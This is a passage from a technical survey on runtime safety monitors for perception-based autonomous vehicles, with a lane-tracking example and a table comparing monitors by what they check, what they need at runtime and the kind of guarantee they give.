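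Suppose the lane-tracking car is driving at 2.5 m/s and the network outputs (0.6, 0) when the car is 1.2 m from the line. A monitor for temporal requirements could check whether the car has stayed within 2 m of the line for the last second, or within 1.5 m for the last five seconds. Neither check would show that the same estimate would break the invariant if the car were driving at 3.0 m/s.

The table compares these monitors with those from earlier sections. A guarantee is "logical" if it follows by proof from stated assumptions, and "statistical" if it holds with a certain probability for data like the calibration data.

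| Monitor | What it checks | Needed at runtime | Conditions covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant monitor | The current state satisfies the invariant | Ground truth, and anything else in the invariant | Those of the moment | Logical, for the current state |
| Contract monitor, Astorga and colleagues | Acting on the estimate preserves the invariant | Ground truth and estimate | All modelled latent variables at this ground truth | Logical, within the model |
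| Preimage, Miao and colleagues | Which true states fit the estimate | Estimate | Those in the training data | Logical if the set contains the true state, which is a statistical matter |
| Inverse contract, Sun and colleagues | Which true values fit the estimate | Estimate and the vehicle's own state | Those in the training data | Statistical |
| Weakest assumption, Păsăreanu and colleagues | The sequence of estimates is certain to be safe | Estimates and a known start | Any perception error, with modelled motion | Logical, within the model |
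| Image detector, Chakraborty and colleagues | The image comes from a state that leads to failure | Current image | Scenes like those in calibration, at one speed | Statistical |
| Worst-case tube, Lin and colleagues | Some permitted errors lead to failure | True state, or a known earlier state and the time since | All errors and disturbances within the bounds | Logical, given the bounds |
| Safety forecast, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* | The chance of being safe k steps later | Recent images | Those in the calibration data | Statistical |
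| Latent safety filter, *AnySafe* | The proposed action leads to failure in the world model | Images and proposed action | Only differences that the encoder keeps | None that carries over automatically to the real system |
| Temporal monitor, Hoxha and colleagues | Recent margins satisfy the chosen requirement | Recent images | Those of the current run | Statistical |
| Reference-image monitor, *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* | Images match or avoid references in the required order | Images so far and reference images | Those of the current run | Statistical, for each condition |
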